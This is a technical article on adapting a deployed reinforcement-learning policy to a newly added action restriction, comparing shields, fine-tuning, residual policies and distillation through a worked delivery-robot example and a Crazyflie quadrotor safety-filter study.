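# Adapting a deployed policy to a new action restriction without full retraining

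## What a new action restriction does to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule, learned by trial and error, that maps each observed situation to an action. Such policies control robots, automated vehicles and game-playing programs. Developers usually train a policy in simulation before deploying it, and some hazards are discovered only after deployment. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) argue that designers cannot foresee every catastrophic action, and give the example of a dog jumping in front of an automated car for the first time.

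Once operators know that an action is dangerous, they can add an action restriction, a rule imposed after training that forbids certain actions in certain states. A shield enforces the rule at runtime by checking the policy's chosen actions and blocking forbidden ones before the machine carries them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from earlier work on control software, and required that a shield forbid an action only if it could endanger safe behaviour. Operators can add a shield to a policy that has finished training, so the machine obeys the new rule at once. However, it may perform poorly, because the policy was trained without the restriction. Training a new policy from scratch would fix this but often takes a lot of computation, and several other methods need less.

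### States, actions and return

At each step the program observes a state $s$, a description of the current situation, and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward $r$, a number that scores the step. One full run is an episode, and its total reward is the return. (Many researchers multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.) A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$.

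The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over possible outcomes. The value of an action therefore depends on the values of later actions. If a restriction removes one of those later actions, the earlier values are wrong too, even in states where the restriction forbids nothing.

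### How a shield blocks an action

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort shields by what they do to an action: masking, replacement or projection.

Masking suits policies that choose from a list of discrete actions. An action mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. Let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if the restriction allows action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if it does not. The masked policy is then

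$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} m(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and a mask removes the most probable one. The other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. Their ratio stays the same, but the policy hardly ever took either action, so training did little to make that ratio accurate. Under the mask, this poorly trained ratio can determine the machine's main behaviour. The formula also fails in a state where the restriction allows no action. Shperberg and colleagues hand control to a default policy there, while Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, permit the actions with the lowest computed risk.

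In replacement, the shield checks the action the policy has chosen and substitutes a fallback if the restriction forbids it. Pranger and Könighofer list several fallbacks: doing nothing, braking, the safest available action, or the permitted action with the highest action value. The choice of fallback directly affects the return. A machine that brakes at every intervention (each time the shield changes the proposed action) may stay safe but never finish its task. Picking the permitted action with the highest value seems better, although those values predate the restriction.

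Projection applies to continuous actions such as steering angles or motor thrusts. The shield, here a safety filter, executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the policy proposes 30 degrees of steering and the limit is 20, the car steers 20. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which discrete actions often lack. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection also concentrates actions at the edge of the permitted range, because every excessive proposal is moved there. Masks are usually used for discrete actions, but *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents masks for continuous ones. One of these removes the forbidden part of the probability distribution and rescales the rest.

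### Blocking an action leaves the policy as it was

None of these devices changes the policy's parameters. For example, a survey drone might learn to approach its landing pad at full speed and brake hard at the end. The operator then finds that hard braking is dangerous and caps it, and a shield enforces the cap by softening the manoeuvre. The policy still approaches at full speed, so the drone overshoots the pad and has to circle back. A policy trained under the cap would slow down earlier. The mistake therefore happens many steps before the shield first intervenes, in states where the restriction forbids nothing.

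The policy may also keep proposing nearly the same blocked action, because the machine is often in nearly the same state after the shield overrides an action. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, cite control engineering studies in which this produced "chattering", a wasteful oscillation between proposal and override. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reports between 241 and 1,354 interventions when shielded controllers ran 200 times in each of several obstacle layouts. The interventions recurred because the unrepaired controllers met the same obstacles on every run.

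Whether further training behind the shield fixes both problems depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by adding the reward to the highest action value in the next state. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that this rule converges to the values of a world without any blocking, provided that learning keeps visiting every combination of state and action. A strict shield violates this condition, since the machine never executes the forbidden action. But this doesn't help a policy that is already in use, because the forbidden action's old, high value stays in the table and the rule keeps passing it back to earlier states. The remedy is to take the highest value among permitted actions only, as Krasowski and colleagues describe.

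Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, behave differently. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a case with four equally likely actions, each with a score that a neural network turns into a probability. Without a mask, a reward of 1 for the first action pushes its score up by 0.75 and the other three down by 0.25 each. With the third action masked, the changes are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Training therefore doesn't directly correct the masked action's score, though changes elsewhere in the network may shift it incidentally. Training does help in earlier states, where the policy becomes less likely to choose the old route because it now leads to lower returns. A policy can therefore learn the detour and still propose the forbidden action if it reaches a state where it used to take that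 action.

### Unavoidable and recoverable loss

Some of the return that disappears when the shield goes on is gone for good. Write $\pi_0$ for the base policy, meaning the policy as deployed, and $\pi_0^{S}$ for the shielded policy, which is the unchanged base policy together with the shield. Let $J^{*}_{R}$ be the expected return of the best policy that obeys the restriction. The total drop then splits in two:

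$$J(\pi_0) - J(\pi_0^{S}) = \underbrace{\left[J(\pi_0) - J^{*}_{R}\right]}_{\text{unavoidable loss}} + \underbrace{\left[J^{*}_{R} - J(\pi_0^{S})\right]}_{\text{recoverable loss}}$$

The drone unavoidably loses the extra seconds that any gentle approach takes, but the time it spends circling is recoverable. Adaptation can only reduce the recoverable loss, so when that loss is close to zero, no form of retraining will help.

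The unavoidable loss can be negative, because a mediocre base policy may perform worse than the best policy that obeys the restriction. Nobody knows $J^{*}_{R}$ outside small problems, so experimenters tend to substitute the performance of a fully retrained policy. If that policy falls short of the best, they underestimate the recoverable loss.

A shield that must verify safety in advance may also reject safe actions, as Krasowski and colleagues note. No policy that complies with the shield can recover the return lost to these rejections, so recovering it requires a less conservative shield.

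### Two extremes and three cheap repairs

The simplest option is to leave the base policy unchanged behind the shield, which gives a baseline that every other option has to beat. This needs no training data and no computation beyond the shield's checks, and it cannot damage anything the policy has learned. But because the policy doesn't change, it also recovers none of the performance lost to the restriction.

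Full retraining starts a new policy from random parameters and keeps the shield on throughout. Oh and colleagues give the strongest argument for it. They prove that if a filter prevents every failure and leaves every safe action alone, a policy that is optimal behind the filter earns the same return, when run through it, as the best safe policy. The recoverable loss then shrinks to zero as training converges. In their simulated driving tasks the filters only approximated this ideal, but policies trained behind them still matched or exceeded the final return of the unfiltered baselines. Those policies learned with the filter from the beginning, so the experiment tests retraining and not the repair of an old policy. The drawback of full retraining is that it must be repeated each time the rules change. *Follow the STARs* (2025) makes this criticism of methods that build rules into training,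 and presents the shield as the way to avoid the problem.

Fine-tuning briefly continues training the base policy's parameters with the restriction in force. The policy is already competent, so it may need to learn little more than how to work around the restriction. After an intervention, the designer must choose whether to record the action the policy proposed, the action the machine executed, or the proposed action with a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues found that adding penalties to a shield improved training on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Fine-tuning can alter every parameter, including those that unrelated skills depend on.

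A residual policy leaves the base policy frozen and adds a correction to its output. For continuous actions, the proposed action is $\pi_0(s) + f(s)$, where $f$ is a small trainable policy whose output starts near zero. For discrete actions, the correction can be added to the action scores before they become probabilities. The operator can restore the old policy by switching $f$ off, but while $f$ is on, it may also change behaviour in states unrelated to the restriction.

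Distillation uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the actions of another system, here the shielded policy or the shield. The operator collects states and the actions the machine executed in them, then trains the policy until its proposals match those actions. This needs no reward signal and can make interventions rare. But a perfect copy of the shielded policy gets only the same return, so the drone would learn to brake softly and still arrive too fast.

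### Four questions for every option

How much return does the option recover? With the shield on in every measurement, a convenient yardstick is the recovered share of the recoverable loss:

$$\frac{J(\text{adapted policy}) - J(\pi_0^{S})}{J^{*}_{R} - J(\pi_0^{S})}$$

The untouched policy scores 0 and the best obedient policy scores 1. A botched adaptation scores below 0.

The number of training steps is the usual measure of the data and computation that adaptation requires, but the source of the data can matter more. A million steps in a simulator may be easier to obtain than an hour on a real machine, and some operators no longer have the simulator or the reward function used to train the base policy.

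Capability erosion occurs when adapting a policy worsens its performance in tasks or states to which the restriction does not apply. A test of only the restricted task cannot detect this loss, so experimenters must also measure performance on the old tasks.

Interventions per episode and the return with the shield off both indicate how far the adapted policy depends on the shield. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask in a small strategy game, then removed the mask. The agents had reached a return of 40 on every map, but without the mask it fell to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, where they made about 150 invalid selections per episode. Their setup differs from the deployed case because the mask covered moves that the game's rules made impossible and was present from the start of training. The same mechanism still applies, since a masked action's score receives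 no direct correction in either case.

The shield normally stays on after adaptation because fine-tuning, residual policies and distillation at best make forbidden proposals less likely. None of them by itself guarantees that the policy will obey the restriction in states missing from the training data. Even the proof by Oh and colleagues applies to a policy and its filter together. The policy alone may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely without losing return, because the filter turns them into safe ones.

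Keeping the shield on is also risky if the policy was adapted to work without it. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot policy that learned from a shield's feedback to work without the shield. In one trial, the policy passed through a region where the shield tends to intervene and placed an onion correctly without incurring any safety cost. When the experimenters turned the shield back on, the combined system followed the shield's behaviour on both tasks tested and lost the learned policy's task progress. Operators therefore have to test the adapted policy and the shield together.

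## A worked example: a delivery robot loses its shortcut

In this invented example, a robot carries parcels across a building and makes at most two decisions per delivery. At the start it goes left with probability 0.95 or right with probability 0.05. The right-hand corridor leads straight to the recipient, for a return of 6. The left-hand corridor leads to a junction, where the robot takes a shortcut through a loading bay with probability 0.98, for a return of 10, or a long detour with probability 0.02, for a return of 2. Only the robot's choices are random, and rewards are not discounted.

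From the junction onwards, this policy earns 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 2 = 9.84 on average. Over a whole delivery, it earns an average of 0.95 × 9.84 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.65.

Then forklifts begin to use the loading bay, and the operator forbids the shortcut. An action mask at the junction removes it, so the robot always takes the detour once it gets there. It still goes left 95% of the time, and the shielded policy earns 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.2. The best policy that obeys the restriction always goes right and earns 6. Of the total drop of 7.45, 9.65 − 6 = 3.65 is therefore unavoidable and 6 − 2.2 = 3.8 is recoverable. (For a flawless policy, which would have earned 10, the restriction costs 4. The base policy was already 0.35 short of that.)

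If $q$ is the probability of going right, the return behind the shield is $2 + 4q$. Adaptation can only help by raising $q$.

### Locating the loss

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, shows which decisions account for a gap between two policies. It uses the advantage of an action, meaning how much more return the action brings than the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

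$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards under the policy $\pi$. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and episodes of $T$ steps,

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The advantages are those of $\pi$, evaluated at the states and actions encountered when running $\pi'$. Kakade and Langford worked with discounted returns. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves an equivalent version for fixed-length episodes without discounting, and also credits work by Howard from 1960. The proof uses the fact that, on average, each advantage equals the reward received plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Adding these up over an episode cancels the values of the states in between and leaves the return of $\pi'$ minus the return of $\pi$.

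To check the lemma on the robot, let $\pi$ be the base policy and $\pi'$ the shielded one. At the start the two policies behave identically, so the average advantage there is zero. At the junction the detour has an advantage of 2 − 9.84 = −7.84, and the shielded policy reaches the junction in 95% of deliveries. The product is 0.95 × (−7.84) = −7.45, which matches the observed drop.

We can also use the lemma to find where the shielded policy can improve, by taking that policy as $\pi$. The junction now has only one permitted action, so that action's advantage is zero. At the start, going right has an advantage of 6 − 2.2 = 3.8 and going left has an advantage of 2 − 2.2 = −0.2. A policy that always goes right therefore gains 3.8, which is the entire recoverable loss, and the gain comes from the choice at the start. The shield intervenes only at the junction, about 93 times per 100 deliveries,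 so retraining the policy only on data from those interventions would recover none of the loss.

Reusing value estimates from before the restriction is worse here than discarding them. Under the base policy, going left had an advantage of 0.19 and going right had one of −3.65. An adaptation method that reuses these numbers will make the robot go left even more often until it has relearned the value of the left-hand corridor.

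### Fine-tuning is slow when the policy is confident

Suppose the policy stores a score $\theta$ for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$, a rule called softmax. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, derive how the return responds to a small change in one score. Without discounting, their formula becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

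where $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to the state per episode. Huang and Ontañón proved that updates computed from masked probabilities follow the true gradient of the masked policy, so the formula still applies with the shield on. The robot visits the start once per delivery, and the gradient for the score of going right is 0.05 × 3.8 = 0.19.

If the base policy had gone right with probability 0.001, the advantage would be slightly larger, at almost 4, but the gradient would be only about 0.004 because the policy would rarely take the better action. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, the original robot goes right more often than left after 32 updates, while the one that starts at 0.001 needs about 1,270.

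*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a general bound for a single decision like this one. After $t$ updates, the remaining shortfall is at most proportional to $1/(t c^2)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. Lowering that probability from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the bound 2,500 times larger. The bound describes the worst case, and the robot's actual slowdown is about fortyfold. Having more actions can also delay learning. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a case in which softmax training needs a number of updates proportional to the number of actions before it can leave a poor region.

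In practice the robot has to estimate its gradients from deliveries. It goes right once in 20 deliveries, or once in 1,000 for the confident version, and until it first does so, it has no evidence that the corridor is better.

Part of the delay comes from the learning rule and is avoidable. The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, removes the probability factor, so each score changes in proportion to the advantage alone. Agarwal and colleagues show that its convergence rate with exact gradients doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. At the same learning rate of 0.1, the original robot would need 8 updates to prefer the right-hand corridor, and the confident robot would need 18. But the robot still has to estimate the advantage of going right. Kakade and Langford estimate advantages by trying actions with equal probability, which would send the robot right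 in half of its trial deliveries. In this building, that would raise the average return during data collection from 2.2 to 4. An operator might not accept random trials on a machine with more dangerous options.

Full retraining starts with equal scores, so $q$ is 0.5 and the untrained policy earns 4, which is already more than the shielded policy earns. Retraining takes about 30 updates to reach $q$ = 0.95, where the return is 5.8, and fine-tuning takes about 60. This comparison makes retraining look better than it would in practice, because the policy in this example only has to learn two choices. A real robot would also have to relearn how to steer and avoid people.

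The example also depends on the robot being able to handle the right-hand corridor, where it has practised in only one delivery out of 20. Suppose it drives so badly there that it earns 1 instead of 6. The shielded policy then averages 1.95, and going right has an advantage of −0.95. Fine-tuning would make the robot avoid the corridor and so get even less practice there, even though a competent robot would earn the most by going that way. *Muesli* (2021) uses the performance difference lemma to make the related point that performance can fall when a policy starts to visit a state more often without having trained in it.

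Kakade and Langford give a two-state example of such a trap. At first the policy spends 20% of its time in the state where it most needs to improve. Learning in the other state makes the policy stay there, and the share of time it spends in the state that needs improvement falls as low as one in ten million. The average reward then stays flat for a very long time, even though the policy is far from optimal.

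### A correction with a limit

Designers often cap the corrections that a residual policy adds to the base scores to keep it from completely overriding the base policy. At the start, the robot's score for going left exceeds its score for going right by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If each correction can be at most 1 in either direction, the best residual raises the score for right by 1 and lowers the score for left by 1. The gap shrinks to 0.94, $q$ rises to 0.28, and the return is about 3.1. With a cap of 2, right scores higher than left, $q$ rises to 0.74, and the return is about 5.0. The two residuals recover 24% and 73% of the recoverable loss.

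The right cap depends on how confident the base policy is. For the robot that goes right once in 1,000 deliveries, the gap between the scores is 6.9, and even a cap of 2 raises the return only from 2.0 to 2.2. Freezing the base policy doesn't speed up learning either. The correction is added to the same scores, so its first gradient is again 0.19, or 0.004 for the confident robot.

In exchange, the cap limits the damage a bad correction can do. With a cap of 1, the odds between any two actions can change by at most a factor of 7.4, and with a cap of 2, by at most a factor of 55. The same compromise appears in later experiments with bounded residuals on harder tasks.

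### Copying every shielded delivery gains nothing

Distillation copies the shielded deliveries, in which the robot goes left at the start 95% of the time and always takes the detour at the junction. A perfect copy does the same and earns 2.2. The loss comes from the choice at the start, which the shield never corrects. *SCAPE* (2021), a paper on robot control, states the general rule that plain imitation does not let an agent improve beyond the performance of its demonstrations. The copy does stop proposing the shortcut, so interventions fall from 93 per 100 deliveries to none, and it would obey the restriction in this building even with the mask switched off.

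Copying only the best deliveries does help. Those that earned 6 all went right, so a policy trained only on them always goes right and recovers the full 3.8. Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that such filtering works because, when rewards are sparse, imitating filtered data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The drawback is that the filter keeps only one delivery in 20.

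*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) gives an example of how much data roboticists collect. It ran filtered imitation for 20 rounds of 20 attempts, keeping the successful attempts and retraining the policy after each round. Success rates rose at first and then levelled off. The same 400 attempts would give the delivery robot about 20 good examples. The confident robot would have a 67% chance of getting none, unless retraining between rounds had already changed its behavior.

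The filter also needs a suitable threshold. If it keeps every completed delivery, it removes nothing, because the detour also delivers the parcel, and the return stays at 2.2. A threshold of 9 would have suited the old policy, but now it keeps nothing.

Instead of discarding the poor deliveries, a designer can train a policy that takes the desired return as an extra input. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data this method reweights the recorded behaviour $\beta$:

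$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_{\beta}(g \mid s,a)}{P_{\beta}(g \mid s)}$$

where $g$ is the desired return. If the operator asks for 6, the probability of going right becomes 0.05 × 1/0.05 = 1. The bad deliveries help to train the network as well, which may save data.

Both methods need nearly deterministic outcomes, because they do not distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose the detour yields 20 in one delivery out of ten and nothing in the others, so its average is still 2. About two thirds of the deliveries that earn at least 6 now go left. A policy that copies them goes right only 34% of the time and earns 3.4 on average. If the operator sets the other policy's target return to 20, it always goes left and earns 2 on average.

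Long tasks are harder still, because an episode must go well throughout to pass the filter. If each delivery included two independent choices like the one at the start, only one in 400 would get both right. Methods that learn action values can combine a good first half from one delivery with a good second half from another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that such methods did better on most of the benchmark datasets they tested, although a simple one became unstable when the data covered few situations.

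A finer filter selects single actions instead of whole deliveries. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) includes a proof that a policy which imitates only actions with positive advantage outperforms the original. For the shielded robot, this filter retains the move right, which has an advantage of 3.8, and drops the move left, which has an advantage of −0.2. With value estimates from before the restriction, it would do the opposite. No filter can supply an action that the base policy never takes, so if the robot had never gone right, its records would contain nothing worth copying. The guarantee in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) accounts for this limit.

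### A second building where the shortcut is still legal

The same robot also works in a second building with the same layout, where no forklifts use the loading bay and the shortcut is still allowed. The policy doesn't receive the building as an input, so it uses the same scores in both. The return in the second building is $9.84 - 3.84q$, so every increase in $q$ that helps in the first building lowers the return in the second. Fine-tuning in the first building alone lowers the second building's return from 9.65 to 6.19 by the time $q$ reaches 0.95, and towards 6 as $q$ rises further.

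Each method in the table adapts the policy only in the first building. Interventions are the number of deliveries per 100 in that building in which the policy would have taken the shortcut without the mask.

| Method | Return, first building | Recoverable loss recovered | Interventions per 100 | Return, second building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy left unchanged | 2.20 | 0% | 93 | 9.65 |
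| Full retraining until $q$ = 0.95 | 5.80 | 95% | 2.5 | 6.00 |
| Fine-tuning until $q$ = 0.95 | 5.80 | 95% | 5 | 6.19 |
| Residual capped at 1, always on | 3.12 | 24% | 71 | 8.76 |
| Residual capped at 2, always on | 4.97 | 73% | 25 | 6.99 |
| Residual capped at 2, on in first building only | 4.97 | 73% | 25 | 9.65 |
| Copying all shielded deliveries | 2.20 | 0% | 0 | 2.20 |
| Copying only deliveries that earned 6 | 6.00 | 100% | 0 | 6.00 |

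Copying all shielded deliveries gives the worst result. It doesn't help in the first building, and it teaches the robot to take the detour in the second, where the shortcut is legal. Fine-tuning leaves the choice at the junction unchanged, because the mask prevents any score there from receiving a gradient. Such choices are less protected in a large neural network, and experiments with the computer game NetHack measure the resulting losses.

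Including the old task in the training data is a common precaution, but it hardly helps here because the policy has no way to tell the buildings apart. With equal numbers of deliveries from both buildings, the average return is $5.92 + 0.08q$, which never exceeds 6. If the second building receives more than about 51% of deliveries, the best shared choice is to keep going left and take the detour in the first building.

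If the residual switches on only in the first building, the robot runs exactly the old policy in the second and earns 9.65 there, while earning 4.97 in the first. This requires a reliable signal of which building the robot is in, such as its position on a map. If the residual wrongly switched on in one of every ten deliveries in the second building, the return there would fall to 9.38. The operator could instead add the building as an input and fine-tune the whole policy, but training in one building could still change behaviour in the other through shared parameters.

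## A quadrotor policy left unchanged behind a safety filter

The delivery robot was simple enough to solve by hand. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports a comparable experiment on the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor drone, in simulation and in real flight. Some policies were trained without a safety filter and had one switched on only for testing, as happens when an operator adds a filter to a deployed policy. Others were trained with the filter on from the start.

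The study trained every policy from scratch, so it compares only leaving a policy unchanged with retraining it in full. It did not test fine-tuning, residual policies or distillation. It can therefore show how much a repair that takes less compute than full retraining might gain, but not whether any such repair would achieve that gain.

### The flight task

The simulated drone has to fly one figure-eight in five seconds. Its policy sets the thrust of four rotors 50 times a second, so a flight lasts 250 steps. Each step earns a reward of $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the drone and the point it should have reached. The maximum return is 250. Training used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, with five random seeds per setting. Each policy then flew from the same 100 starting points.

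The rules limit the drone's position, speed, tilt and rotation. The permitted box is 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so the path leaves it at the edges. A drone that followed the path exactly, except where it had to stay inside the box, would always be within about 12 cm of its target and lose less than 3% of the reward on any step. Any larger loss probably comes from the other limits, the filter's safety margin, or how the policy responds when the filter overrides it.

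### How the filter checks and corrects an action

The study used a model predictive safety filter, which plans a short flight before it lets an action through. At every step:

1. The policy reads the drone's state and proposes four thrusts.
2. A numerical solver looks for a sequence of 20 inputs, covering the next 0.4 seconds, that keeps the drone within all the limits. Its model of the drone is only approximate, so it predicts a range of possible states instead of a single one, and the whole range has to stay within the limits.
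3. The sequence must end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. This rules out thrusts that are harmless now but leave too little room to brake.
4. Among the sequences that pass, the solver picks the one closest to what the policy wants to do.
5. The drone executes the first input of that sequence, and the process starts again a fiftieth of a second later.

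In step 4, the solver minimises

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j \left\lVert \pi(z_j) - u_j \right\rVert^2$$

where $u_j$ is the planned input $j$ steps ahead, $z_j$ is the predicted state at that time, $\pi(z_j)$ is the policy's proposal there, and $w_j$ is a weight. With $M = 1$, only the current proposal counts, and the filter leaves it alone if it is safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used $M = 1$ in training and $M = 2$ in testing, because taking the next proposal into account made the flights smoother.

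When no sequence satisfies every limit, the solver breaks a limit slightly, with a penalty, so that it always returns an answer. These violations occurred in about 0.2% of training steps, but in none of the tests with the filter on.

### What the filter cost the unchanged policy

The table gives the simulated results. The violation penalty is a fixed amount subtracted from the reward whenever the drone breaks a limit. The correction penalty, with weight $\alpha$, grows with the size of the filter's correction.

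| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Input rate of change, filter on | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha$ = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 | 11.6 ms |
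| Filter, $\alpha$ = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, $\alpha$ = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 | 12.6 ms |

The first row shows the unchanged policy, which earned a return of 222.1 without the filter and 200.2 with it, or 90% as much. A policy trained behind the filter earned 214.1, the best result with the filter on. If that is the best possible return under the restriction, 8.0 of the 21.9 drop was unavoidable and the other 13.9 was recoverable.

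The spread is as large as the recoverable loss. It includes variation across both random seeds and starting points. Because all the policies shared the same starting points, part of the spread should cancel out when they are compared. But the study doesn't report a paired comparison, so the 13.9 points are only a rough estimate.

The policies in the second row trained without the filter, with only a small penalty for breaking limits, yet they recovered 73% of the recoverable loss. This weakens the case for training behind a filter, because most of the benefit may come from learning where the limits are rather than how the filter reacts. However, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 lowered the filtered return to 199.1, slightly below that of the unchanged policy. These policies also broke limits in 67% of their training steps, which would be unacceptable on a real drone.

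Training behind the filter took five times as long per step (11.6 ms against 2.3 ms) because the solver ran at every step. It needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, so it would still take about twice as long overall. The slowdown depends on the simulator. For the real flights, the researchers used a slower simulator that also ran the drone's internal software, and there the filter raised the time per step only from 14.4 to 16.4 ms.

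### Chattering and the real flights

The rate of change in the table measures chattering, the oscillation between the policy's proposals and the filter's overrides. It is calculated by dividing the change in the inputs between consecutive steps by the step length, squaring the results, summing them over the whole flight and taking the square root. The unchanged policy scored 16.4 and the policy trained behind the filter scored 7.5. The spread for the unchanged policy was ±17.0, so its chattering varied widely from flight to flight.

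Chattering can also weaken the safety guarantee, which relies on an estimate of the model's error that may not hold for such rapid changes.

An operator can reduce chattering without changing the policy. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) raised the horizon $M$ from 1 to 10 on a real Crazyflie flown by a conventional controller. The rate of change fell by 80%, from 30.26 to 6.18, and the drone's swing near the boundary shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. In simulation, the longer horizon added about 60% to the solver's running time. The filter also intervened at 194 of 497 time steps, up from 76, because it began correcting earlier, so frequent interventions are not always a bad sign.

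In the real flights of the 2024 study, the drone flew a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, for a maximum possible return of 375. With the filter on, the unchanged policy earned 263.5 and the policy trained behind the filter earned 316.1. This 20% gain, compared with 7% in simulation, is far larger than the spread over five flights (±7.7 and ±1.4). Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter's model fitted the real drone less well, so the filter had to be more conservative and changed the policy's environment more. The policy trained with only a violation penalty, this time of 1, again did nearly as well, earning 311.7. The study doesn't give a real-flight return with the filter off, so we can't tell how much of the loss was unavoidable.

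### A policy that cannot fly without its filter

Training behind the filter has a side effect. When the researchers removed the filter, the best policy's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2.

This happens because unsafe proposals don't reduce the return while the filter is on. If the largest safe value of some input is 0.5, the filter changes a proposal of 0.6 or 3 to 0.5, and the reward is the same. Proposals can therefore drift far beyond the limit during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes this design as treating the filter as part of the environment. The alternative is to build the filter into the policy, so that the policy being trained is itself safe.

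The correction penalty gives the policy a reason to propose what the drone will actually do. The reward becomes

$$r - \alpha \left\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \right\rVert^2$$

With $\alpha$ = 1, the penalty in the example is 0.01 for proposing 0.6 and 6.25 for proposing 3. With $\alpha$ = 10, both penalties are ten times as large.

This tenfold increase raised the return without the filter from 31.2 to 210.7, the same as with the filter. But the spread was ±50.0, so some flights still went badly, and every policy in the study broke limits without the filter. The higher penalty also lowered the filtered return by 3.4 points. At $\alpha$ = 100 the filtered return fell to 202.4, close to that of the unchanged policy, perhaps because a heavy penalty keeps the drone too far from the limits. Later experiments on driving show that fine-tuning can use the same kind of penalty.

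Other work reports the same dependence on the filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), agents trained behind a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes without one, and the paper uses distillation to remove this dependence. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) avoided it by adding a reward for safer actions to training behind a filter. Their humanoid robot then ran without the filter.

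The dependence may not matter to an operator who always keeps the filter on, but it does matter if the filter fails or the restriction turns out to be temporary. Without the filter, the unchanged policy would immediately go back to 222.1, while the policy trained with $\alpha$ = 1 would barely fly.

### When training behind a filter can reach the best safe return

The proof by Oh and colleagues specifies the filter needed for full retraining to recover everything. The largest safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For a state $s$ in this set, let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions guaranteed to keep the machine inside the set. A perfect filter $\phi$ maps every proposed action to one in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and leaves actions already in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ unchanged.

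With such a filter, the following holds for any estimate $V$ of the value of future states:

$$\max_{a}\left\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]\right\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]\right\}$$

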